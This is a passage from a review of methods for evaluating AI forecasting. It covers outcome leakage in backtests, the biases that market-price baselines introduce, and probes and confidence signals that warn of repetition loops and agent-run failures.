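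They call this a strong hypothesis rather than a proven leak, because nobody had a record of what the engine would have returned at the time. A filter that checks pages for later facts cannot catch this kind of leak, since the pages contain none. An old ranking method or plain keyword matching would avoid the problem but might make the searches much worse.

### What the question gives away

A model can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that the tester included it. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might include this question because the answer was known by then. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known in 2025 was "no". A model given the test date can deduce this without any information about her health.

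Paleka and colleagues found similar questions in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had built one of these datasets from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. It included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved that early if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had this flaw. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. These figures don't measure how often models deduce answers this way. The solution is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

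Writing questions from old news stories creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset built this way included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a named Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. To offset this bias, the dataset also included altered versions of the questions that had the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. News-based questions can also miss failures. Journalists write less about a company after it closes, so a question about its later revenue, which would be zero, is unlikely to appear.

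### How much a partial leak is worth

A model that half remembers an outcome gains more than half the benefit of knowing it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this from a simple assumption they call convex pull. Let $p$ be the model's honest forecast, using only legitimate information, and let $o$ be the outcome, 1 or 0. Leaked information moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome:

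$$p_{\text{leaked}} = (1-w)\,p + w\,o$$

Subtracting $o$ from both sides gives the remaining error, and squaring it gives the Brier score for that question:

$$p_{\text{leaked}} - o = (1-w)(p-o)$$

$$(p_{\text{leaked}} - o)^2 = (1-w)^2\,(p-o)^2$$

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens. The squared error is 0.7², or 0.49. If $w$ is 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the answer, to 0.65, and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.35², or about 0.12. If $w$ is 0.3, the squared error falls by 51%.

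The same leak improves the score far less on an easy question. If the honest forecast is 0.9 and the event happens, the squared error is only 0.01, and a $w$ of 0.5 reduces it by less than 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates a score most on surprising events, which also best distinguish good forecasters from mediocre ones. The proportion of questions with a leak is a poor measure of the damage unless one also knows how hard those questions were.

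Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They trained two copies of an open model on text that differed only in its made-up news items about forecasting questions. The first copy's items stated the outcomes, and the second copy's did not. One item per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The two copies did equally well on questions with no planted items.

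With 16 items per question, the formula predicted the gain to within the margin of error in four of the five groups of questions, which were divided by difficulty. With 64 items, it did so in three. It overestimated the gain most on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read. The formula also assumes that leaked information always points toward the truth, although a model could misremember an outcome or misread an updated page.

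### Measuring leakage and adjusting the score

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, with gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the crowd's forecasts. An auditor using the common check would have attributed all four gaps to leakage, but a model's background knowledge is more current for the months just after its cutoff than for later ones, and it may legitimately use that knowledge.

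They also prove that backtest scores alone, however many there are, cannot separate memorized outcomes from fresher knowledge. An auditor needs information from outside the test, such as a reliable cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff. A sudden jump in error at that date therefore suggests leakage.

Another option is to compare the model with one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the first model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, while the comparison model goes from 0.15 to 0.19 on the same questions. The comparison model's rise of 0.04 reflects harder questions and older knowledge. The first model's score rose by 0.06, so the extra 0.02 is the estimated leakage. Adding that to 0.12 gives an adjusted score of 0.14.

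The comparison model has to benefit from recent knowledge roughly as much as the tested model does. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in the open model Qwen3.5 when they compared it with GPT-5, but their leakage estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

A jump at the cutoff cannot simply be added to a score. In the experiment with planted leaks, the jump was 0.052, but the leaked items had improved the earlier scores by only 0.024 on average. The rest came mainly from the model learning to lean toward "no", because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made its later forecasts worse.

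Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in four leading models and found none that was significant at the model's own cutoff. A separate comparison with forecasts that related models had made in real time did show a jump of 0.078 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other. The lack of significant jumps in the other models is weak evidence against leakage, because the test could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11. It could have missed leakage as large as the 0.034 gap between superforecasters and the public.

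### Filters, archives and worst-case tests

Many developers try to keep leaks out instead of correcting for them. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran date-limited searches, then had a second language model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, remove any result that contained information from after the date limit. Another model checked 10,000 of the remaining results and flagged 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the checking model had passed.

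That rate is per search result, and a forecast uses several. OracleProto allowed up to 20 results per forecast, and in a related experiment the filter kept about 40% of results, which would leave about 8 of the 20. If leaks were spread evenly and independently, about one forecast in ten would have included at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share may be lower, and many leaked facts would not be enough to answer the question.

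In that experiment, four models answered 300 questions with and without the filter. Their accuracy scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 12.65 to 16.35 points higher with date limits alone. That difference is larger than the gap between any two of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark, which were all within 11 points of each other. Leakage doesn't explain all of it, because the filter also removed legitimate material, such as schedules of coming events and speculation about them, and some of the pages it removed mixed later facts with useful older ones.

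A filter with access to the answer could do more harm, because it may remove legitimate evidence that happens to support the correct answer. Ma and colleagues raise this concern about *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), whose system blocks later pages and any others that reveal the answer.

Even with a perfect filter, OracleProto would measure foresight over only a very short period, because models may read anything published up to the day before a question officially resolves. For a question about a race in Monaco, a report of the result was dated that last permitted day, so the model only had to read the report to answer, which the date rules allowed.

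Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, estimated how much leakage could have affected their own forecasting system. They had a language model check the search results for leaks of later information and reviewed 502 of its decisions by hand. The model caught 16 of 25 leaks and raised 65 false alarms. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained leaks. The system's Brier score, before the final adjustments to its forecasts, was 0.1159. Removing everything the model had flagged changed it to 0.1161. In what they call the worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% for every question that had at least five flags, and the score became 0.1166.

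This is reassuring but isn't a true worst case. The checker missed 9 of the 25 leaks. A single page stating the answer can also be enough to leak it, yet a question with four flags kept its original forecast. The tiny change also suggests that very few questions reached five flags. A small live test provides better evidence because its questions were still open, so no outcome could leak. The system scored 0.100 on the 64 that closed within days, though these were different questions and too few for a precise estimate.

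Another way to look for leaks is to inspect a model's stated reasons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks each explanation into separate claims, checks when each became known, and estimates how much the later ones influenced the forecast. This distinguishes decisive leaks from harmless ones. But if memory can influence a forecast without appearing in the written reasoning, as Li and colleagues found, the method will miss some leaks.

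Saving search results before the outcome, as Tao and colleagues did, prevents leaks from both updated pages and later rankings. But a model can then read only what someone thought to search for at the time, and the archive loses its value for testing new models once their training data include the outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) addresses both limits by generating new questions for any past date and combining an archive with screened live search. Live search makes the test more realistic, but its results can still contain leaks that the screening misses.

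### Events that nobody could have predicted

When a model predicts an event that nobody could have foreseen, that is strong evidence that its training data included information from after the forecast date. Sarkar and Vafa prompted Llama 2 with excerpts from 1,000 earnings calls held between September and November 2019 and asked what risks each company would face in 2020. They told it to use only information available at the time. It still mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its answers, although the term did not exist when the calls took place. Without the instruction, it did so in 12.2%.

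They also asked the model to pick the winners of US House elections from 2014 to 2022, using the candidates' biographies. In very close races it was right 70% to 80% of the time. Accuracy should be close to 50% in these races, because even a favorite who ends up in a near tie is about as likely to lose as to win. The result is evidence that the model remembered the winners only if the biographies contained no trace of who won. The races of November 2022 would have made a useful comparison, because Llama 2's main training data ended that September.

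Sarkar and Vafa acknowledge that passing such a test doesn't show that a model is free of leakage. The model may have memorized other outcomes, or its answers may draw on memorized information without mentioning it. Still, a failing result is evidence of leakage rather than skill, because no legitimate forecasting skill could produce it.

Cruder methods do mistake easy questions for leaked ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro counted a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer with more than 95% confidence, and 27.1% of the questions met this test. Without those questions, the Brier score of the best model, a version of Claude, worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. But the human forecasters' score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, even though they had made their forecasts before the outcomes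 were known. The rule must therefore have removed many questions that were just easy.

The rule would worsen even an honest forecaster's score. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 96% chance and 96 of them happen, the Brier score is 0.038. Removing the confident correct answers leaves only the four misses and raises the score to 0.92. Spiro's requirement that three models agree makes the rule stricter, but the rule still removes successes and keeps failures.

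The rule also misses partial leaks. If leaked information moves a forecast from 0.3 to 0.65 for an event that happened, the squared error falls by three quarters, but the forecast is still far below 95% confidence. Spiro reported results both with and without the suspect questions. The rule was adequate for his main purpose of checking whether the three models made similar errors. If used to correct a forecasting score, it would remove real skill and leave some of the leakage in.

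Flagging forecasts by when their evidence appeared, regardless of whether they were right, avoids much of this bias because it would not systematically remove the successes and keep the failures. The checker that Alur and colleagues used was wrong about 65 of the 81 results it flagged, so discarding all 81 would lose a lot of clean evidence.

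## AI forecasts of open questions, compared with market prices

Testers can avoid leaked outcomes by asking about events that have not happened yet. A model can still score well on these questions without foresight by repeating a prediction market's price, predicting that nothing will change, or answering when the outcome is nearly settled.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often the events occurred, though some important areas showed systematic bias.

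### The effect of asking later

Suppose a market's prices are perfectly calibrated, so that events with a price of 0.97 happen 97% of the time. A forecaster who copies a price $p$ then has an expected Brier score of

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Suppose a market's price is 0.60 when it has months left to run and 0.97 the day before it closes. A system that copies the price has an expected Brier score of 0.24 at the first stage and 0.03 at the second. It would score 0.135 on a benchmark that asks half its questions at each stage. If the organizers instead asked 80% of the questions on the day before closing, its score would improve to 0.071 even though its ability hadn't changed.

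Suppose another forecaster works out, months ahead, that certain events priced at 0.60 have a 75% chance of happening. This forecaster's expected score on those events is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the market. The forecaster has shown real foresight, but the score looks far worse than the 0.03 of someone who copied a price on the last day.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news search results and the current market prices. The models made each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the market's close, so a question first asked 32 days before the close would be asked again at 16, 8 and 4 days, and so on. This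 schedule puts many of the forecasts near the close.

Both the models and the market became more accurate as the events approached. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market early on, but the market overtook them close to the event because traders responded faster to breaking news. Some sports markets stay open during the match, so a late price can partly reflect the current score. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts from the last three hours, arguing that they mostly measure access to live information. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

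The models could have taken their early lead without knowledge of the events. Copying the market's prices would only have produced a tie, but those prices were less well calibrated than GPT-5's forecasts, and the models generally gave more cautious probabilities. If the prices were too extreme, a model could have gained just by moderating them, much as hedging beat "same as now" in the war example.

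In a further experiment on 100 events, models given only market prices did almost as well, on average, as models given both prices and news. Prophet Arena can therefore test whether a model improves on a price, but its raw scores are weak evidence of how well the model would forecast without one.

### Research without the price

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tested 12 models on resolved Polymarket questions without showing them the market price. Each model forecast every question at several past dates. The models could search an archive of 18.8 million news articles, but only those dated no later than the forecast. The test set contained 230 events from March to June 2026. The benchmark is a backtest, but every model had either a stated training cutoff or a release date before the test period.

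Research tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models. GPT-5.5's, for example, fell from 0.698 to 0.564. These scores are higher than those above because most questions had several possible answers and the Brier score adds up the error on each. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. The best model scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498.

Ye and colleagues also divided each event's forecasts into early, middle and late thirds.

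| Forecaster | Early third | Late third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without tools (average) | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with tools (average) | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Market | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The models without tools answered the same questions for the same dates and did not improve, so the improvement in the second row must come from the articles. Between one forecast and the next, the error of the models in that row fell by 0.071 when a lot of new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 when little had.

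Some of those articles may have reported early signs of an event, and others may have reported that it was half over. If a model reads that a parliament's lower house has passed a bill, it should raise its forecast that the bill will become law, but it has mostly recognized how far the process has gone. The scores do not separate this kind of recognition from prediction based on early signs. The market's larger gain is ambiguous in the same way, and traders could also use information that was not in the archive.

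Ye and colleagues removed many of the easiest questions by dropping events whose price had barely moved and events for which the market was already nearly certain of the correct outcome. The second rule relies on hindsight, because it keeps events on which the market was nearly certain and wrong. This should make the market look worse than it was, so its real lead over the models may be larger.

The market outperformed the models even in the early third, whereas several models in Prophet Arena beat the market long before the events resolved. The two benchmarks used different models and events, but the most obvious explanation is that the models in Prophet Arena could start from the market price.

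### Betting on no change

Many forecasting questions are about whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, and the answer is usually no. A forecaster can do well on them by always giving a low probability, and forecasting them better improves the Brier score only a little. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but gives 50% on every coin flip has a Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. Another gives every rare event 5% and does somewhat better than guessing on the coin flips, scoring 0.15 on them. This second forecaster has a better overall score, about 0.10, despite being unable to tell which rare events will happen.

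A fair test therefore has to compare models with the frequency of each outcome. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search, prices or any other context. The reference forecast used the overall share of "yes" answers as the probability for every question. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, it had a Brier score of about 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% lower and therefore more accurate. The larger of two Qwen models was indistinguishable from the reference, and the smaller one was worse. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones.

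Going by the dates Li and colleagues list, these questions came after the training cutoff of only one of the four Claude models, Opus 4.1, although they treat the questions as coming after all four cutoffs. The other three models have cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026, so their training data could include some of the outcomes. Memorized outcomes probably don't explain much of the result, because Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four.

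A more serious limitation is that the reference is a single overall frequency, so a model could beat it just by assigning higher probabilities to the kinds of question that usually resolve "yes", as with Hamill and Juras's two islands. The Claude models scored better on weather (0.123 to 0.166) than on sports (0.195 to 0.208), which could reflect either skill or different frequencies of "yes" outcomes. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the forecasts with market prices, so their study can't show whether the forecasts contained information that the prices lacked.

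### Scoring the difference from the price

A model that isn't given a market price may still draw on prices or other human forecasts from its training data or a search. For example, Paleka and colleagues point out that since May 2023 people had been betting on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and explaining their reasoning online. If a model repeats such forecasts, the claim that it matches human forecasters is circular. Human forecasters can see the crowd's view too, but they have an incentive to improve on it. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, which would allow testers to give it the price openly.

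Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, put this into practice with what they call the Alpha Score. It is the market's Brier score minus the model's, using the price at the deadline for forecasts:

$$\alpha = (b - x)^2 - (p - x)^2$$

Here $b$ is the market price, $p$ is the model's forecast and $x$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecast that copies the market price scores exactly zero, whether the outcome is uncertain or nearly settled.

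Suppose the market price is 0.60 and the model's forecast is 0.80. If the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so the model does better by 0.12. If it doesn't happen, the model does worse by 0.28. On average, the model does better by 0.04 if the true chance is 80%, and worse by 0.04 if it is 60%, as the market price implied. Departing from the price therefore improves the score only if the departures are usually in the right direction and not too large.

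This measure is fairer than a raw score but needs a lot of data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many predictions a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real edge over the market.

| True edge over the market | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

The calculation assumes that the model's forecast typically differs from the market price by 15 percentage points, and that the events are independent and each have close to a 50% chance of happening. Under these assumptions, an edge of 0.02 is large, because a model whose probabilities were exactly right and always 15 points from the price would have an edge of 0.0225.

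Leading models differ by much less than that. The top three in Prophet Arena scored 0.184, 0.189 and 0.194, with gaps of 0.005 between them. Comparing two models takes fewer predictions than the table suggests if their forecasts are similar, but far more than a few hundred if they often disagree.

Real questions are also not independent. Paleka and colleagues note that many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner had a good chance of topping a benchmark and an equally good chance of failing badly. Hundreds of such questions may amount to only a few independent tests.

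Foresight Arena has a working platform, but the leaderboard in the 2026 paper is simulated, and its model names are placeholders. Three simulated forecasters had access to better information than the market, but none beat it by a statistically significant margin in a test of 350 predictions, which shows that a test of that size can miss a real advantage.

### ForecastBench with and without the price

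ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known live comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as stock prices and conflict statistics.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

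On market questions, both the superforecasters and the AI systems could start from the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much this helped, using ForecastBench results as of August 11, 2026. ForecastBench uses the Brier Index, on which a perfect score is 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The index adjusts for question difficulty because different forecasters answered different sets of questions.

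| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, no price in the prompt | 51.5 |
| The same models, price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models barely beat the most naive baseline when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price improved their scores by more than 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by copying it unchanged. These models lack the search tools and other aids that outside teams build, so their results don't show how Cassi's system would do without a price. No outside system has been tested both with and without the price.

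Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. Some of them may have lost only because their information was older. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt, which is a more lenient standard.

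Many of the market questions were nearly settled, with about half of the prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The index also moves when the mix of questions changes. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier. The newer questions were harder for the market, which changed the scale for every forecaster, so a lower score in August than in April does not by itself show a decline in skill.

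Dataset questions come without a crowd forecast, so systems have no market price to copy. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that language models may have an advantage here because the questions reward looking up data and working out base rates. Paleka and colleagues examined an earlier set of questions, half of which came from a database of armed conflict. Many asked whether violence in some region would increase, and a system could do well on those by knowing how rarely violence increases. To show foresight, it would have to beat a forecast based on how often each data series usually changes.

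The two categories also overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a market question on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach with a temperature database. The example is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasting services and so has an interest in the dispute.

### Evidence of information beyond the price

A model can score worse than the market and still provide information that the market price lacks. Suppose a market prices every event in two equally large groups at 0.60, when the true chances are 70% in the first group and 50% in the second. A model correctly rates the first group as more likely but overstates the difference, forecasting 0.90 and 0.30. Its expected Brier score is 0.03 worse than the market's. But a weighted average of two thirds market price and one third model forecast gives exactly 0.70 and 0.50, and its expected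 Brier score is 0.01 better than the market's.

On questions from busy prediction markets, the forecasting system that Alur and colleagues built at Bridgewater did worse than the market alone, but combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market. This result is more informative than a comparison with superforecasters, because copying the market price could not have produced the gain.

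Two other things could explain the gain. First, the prices may have been too extreme, in which case mixing them with almost any cautious forecast would have helped. To rule this out, the combination should also have to beat prices corrected for their usual bias. Second, the result comes from a backtest, in which a few leaked outcomes could produce a small gain. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Bridgewater's small live test could not distinguish the system from the market.

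Cassi's results on ForecastBench avoid the problem of leaked outcomes because the questions were open. Its Brier score was 0.022 better than the market price's on the day forecasts were due, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. Dominus argues that this test needs no correction for the other 526, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi beforehand. But the Institute singled it out for its high rank, presumably on many of the same questions, so luck could have contributed to both the rank and the score. Cassi's system might also have beaten a poor price without any insight of its own, by copying the price for the same event from a busier market.

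Trading profits would be persuasive if they were well documented. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that their company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it, and profits depend on the timing and size of bets as well as the forecasts. Betting $1 on every market in Prophet Arena according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents per dollar.

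Comparisons with people show that AI systems have become strong forecasters, but they cannot settle the matter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In early 2025 the gap was 17.7 points.

The results from Bridgewater and Cassi make it likely that the best systems add some information to market prices, though probably not much. A more direct test would take questions that have the same price well before they close, and check whether the events happen more often when the model's forecast is higher. A model that only copied the price, or applied a general correction for extreme prices, would fail this test because it would give all those questions the same forecast.

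## Alarms for language model failures, before and after the failure begins

Developers also try to forecast when a language model will fail. A monitor scores the output as the model writes and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It can look for failures such as the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same passage over and over until it reaches its length limit. An alarm before the loop begins gives the operator time to stop or restart the answer, but an alarm after 3,000 words of repetition, though correct, comes too late to prevent much of the repetition.

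Most tests score an alarm the same whether it comes before or after the failure begins. De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN that separates the two cases. It applies to any failure that begins at a specific token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step.

### How PREWARN scores an alarm

1. Annotators mark the onset in every failed response.
2. The tester decides how many false alarms are acceptable, for example on 5% of healthy responses. A separate set of validation responses then determines the lowest threshold that stays within this limit.
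3. The monitor runs on the test responses with that threshold unchanged, and the tester records the first alarm in each response.
4. The tester scores alarms before the onset separately from alarms after it.

The *early-warning rate* is the share of detected failures in which the first alarm came before the onset. If a monitor raises an alarm on 8 of 10 loops, and 6 of those alarms come before the loop begins, its detection rate is 80% and its early-warning rate is 75%. The *lead* is the median number of tokens between the first alarm and the onset. *Warning coverage* is the share of tokens that the monitor flags in a window just before the onset, which was 256 tokens long in the experiments. A monitor that flags half of all text will also flag half of that window, so warning coverage is informative only when compared with the share of earlier tokens that the monitor flags.

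Holding the false-alarm rate constant matters because any monitor can warn more often if more false alarms are acceptable. De Negri and colleagues cite an earlier loop detector that had early-detection rates of 64% to 76% but also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy responses.

Some alarms will come before the onset by luck. To measure how many, PREWARN includes a reference that flags tokens at random, just often enough to reach the same false-alarm limit. On Apertus, one of the models in the experiments, it flagged about one token in 10,000. These random alarms went off in 32% of the loops, and 25% of those alarms came before the onset.

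The random alarms also had an AUROC of 0.89. A response's score is its highest token score, and looping responses always run to the length limit, so they have more chances to get a high score, as patients with long hospital stays did.

### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues tested three small open models (Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test response that reached the limit. On the main test set, between 3% and 9% of responses ended in a loop.

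The monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. De Negri and colleagues trained them to raise their scores starting 256 tokens before a failure began. The table gives the results with false alarms limited to 5% of healthy responses.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Loops detected | 100% | 100% | 99% |
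| Early-warning rate of the probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early-warning rate of random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm of the probe | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |

On Apertus, a rule that uses only the length of a response also had an AUROC of 0.999. It raises an alarm at token 4,096 if the model is still writing. Every loop reaches that point and very few healthy responses do, so the rule classifies responses almost perfectly. However, the alarm never comes before the loop begins, and it typically comes 3,276 tokens after.

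Comparing 66% with 25% understates the probe's advantage over random alarms, because the random alarms missed most loops altogether. On Apertus, the probe warned of 66% of all loops, and the random alarms warned of about 8%. On Mistral, the figures were 26% and 6%. The Mistral probe is therefore better than chance, but it mostly recognizes loops that have already begun.

AUROC barely constrains when alarms occur. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the scores of three Apertus probes in two ways, with false alarms limited to 1%. Neither change affected the AUROC, but shuffling the scores within each response raised the early-warning rate to about 95%, while keeping only the highest score in each response lowered it to 1% or 2%.

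Even on Apertus, where the probe did well, many alarms would be false because loops are rare. Out of 1,000 responses, about 32 would loop. The probe would raise an alarm on all of them, in 21 cases before the loop began, and also on about 54 healthy responses. Stopping a healthy response may do little harm, but if the harm is significant, the operator needs a stricter threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the early-warning rate fell to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral.

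De Negri and colleagues also trained *adapted* probes, which read a modified copy of the model's lower layers. On Apertus, adaptation at the same layer raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%. But the share of earlier tokens flagged also rose, from 6% to 35%, while the early-warning rate rose only from 66% to 70%. The adapted probe was mostly flagging the same responses, much sooner and more often. On Mistral, the ordinary probe flagged 3% of the tokens just before the onset and 5% of earlier tokens, so its flags did not become more frequent as a loop approached.

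The results depend on where the annotators place the onset, as they do for sepsis. De Negri and colleagues date a loop from the first time the model writes the passage it later repeats. If that passage is 200 tokens long, an alarm 108 tokens after the onset still comes before the first repeated word. The same alarm would count as a warning if the loop were dated from that word.

Marking the onset too late can also make a late alarm count as an early warning. In the Apertus data, the language model that labeled onsets placed the start of ten loops 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewers did. The corrections barely changed the early-warning rate on the main test set. They lowered the rate from 58% to 46% on programming and medical prompts, which De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, but that set contained only about 25 loops.

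Response length may explain some of the real warnings. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a response still running at that point is already suspect. The probes also flagged healthy responses more often as those responses got longer. A fairer length rule would raise its alarm at the length that only 5% of healthy responses exceed, rather than at the last token. De Negri and colleagues did not include such a rule among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of the probe's warning comes from length alone. About half of the loops on Apertus begin within the first 820 tokens, so the rule could match the probe's 66% only if nearly all healthy responses ended well before that.

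The prompt is another possible cue. Some prompts may lead to loops much more often than others, and a probe that recognized them could raise its alarm at the first token. Each such alarm would count as an early warning, but it would not show that the probe can tell which of ten answers to the same prompt will loop. De Negri and colleagues had ten answers to each prompt but did not report a comparison among answers to the same prompt. Researchers have made that comparison for agents, and the results change the assessment of their failure predictors.

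### Confidence before and after an agent has an answer

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. A failed run can waste a lot of time and money, so operators want to know early which runs to stop. Most studies record only whether a run failed, not where it went wrong, so they measure how early an alarm comes relative to the end of the run.

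*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that research difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. Five open models attempted 646 questions eight times each and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated failed runs from successful ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, none of the signals, including several measures of how uncertain the model was about its next word, exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all of them were still below 0.70.

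The agent has an answer to assess at the last step, but halfway through it may be following a lead that it will soon drop. Li and colleagues looked for phrases such as "try a different approach" and found them in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The average run contained 8.5 such changes of direction. Just before the last change, the agent's confidence had little relation to the final result, but it became steadily more informative over the next five steps.

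Hard questions could cause both frequent changes of direction and uninformative confidence, so Li and colleagues split one model's BrowseComp runs into three groups by how often it had answered each question correctly. In every group, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last change of direction and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

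In the main experiments, agents rated how likely the current step was to turn up useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be correct. That wording might have weakened the early signal, but the AUROC also stayed low until near the end when Li and colleagues asked one model, on two of the benchmarks, for the chance of a correct final answer.

An alarm at the halfway point would have been of little use. If an operator had flagged every run with confidence below 90% at that point, 64% of the flagged runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

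Coding agents were a partial exception. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that coding agents change direction less because their actions alter files and constrain what they can do next. Alternatively, the agents may have been less confident on the harder tasks, regardless of how a particular run was going.

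Nobody can identify the "halfway" point during a run, either, because it depends on when the run will end. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) showed that setting a cutoff this way can leak information about a run's final length. They rebuilt a published failure predictor and tested it a quarter of the way through each run, where its AUROC among runs of the same task was 0.63. When they instead stopped every run after a fixed number of turns, with a similar amount of text available to the predictor, the AUROC fell to 0.57. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

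### Recognizing a hard task

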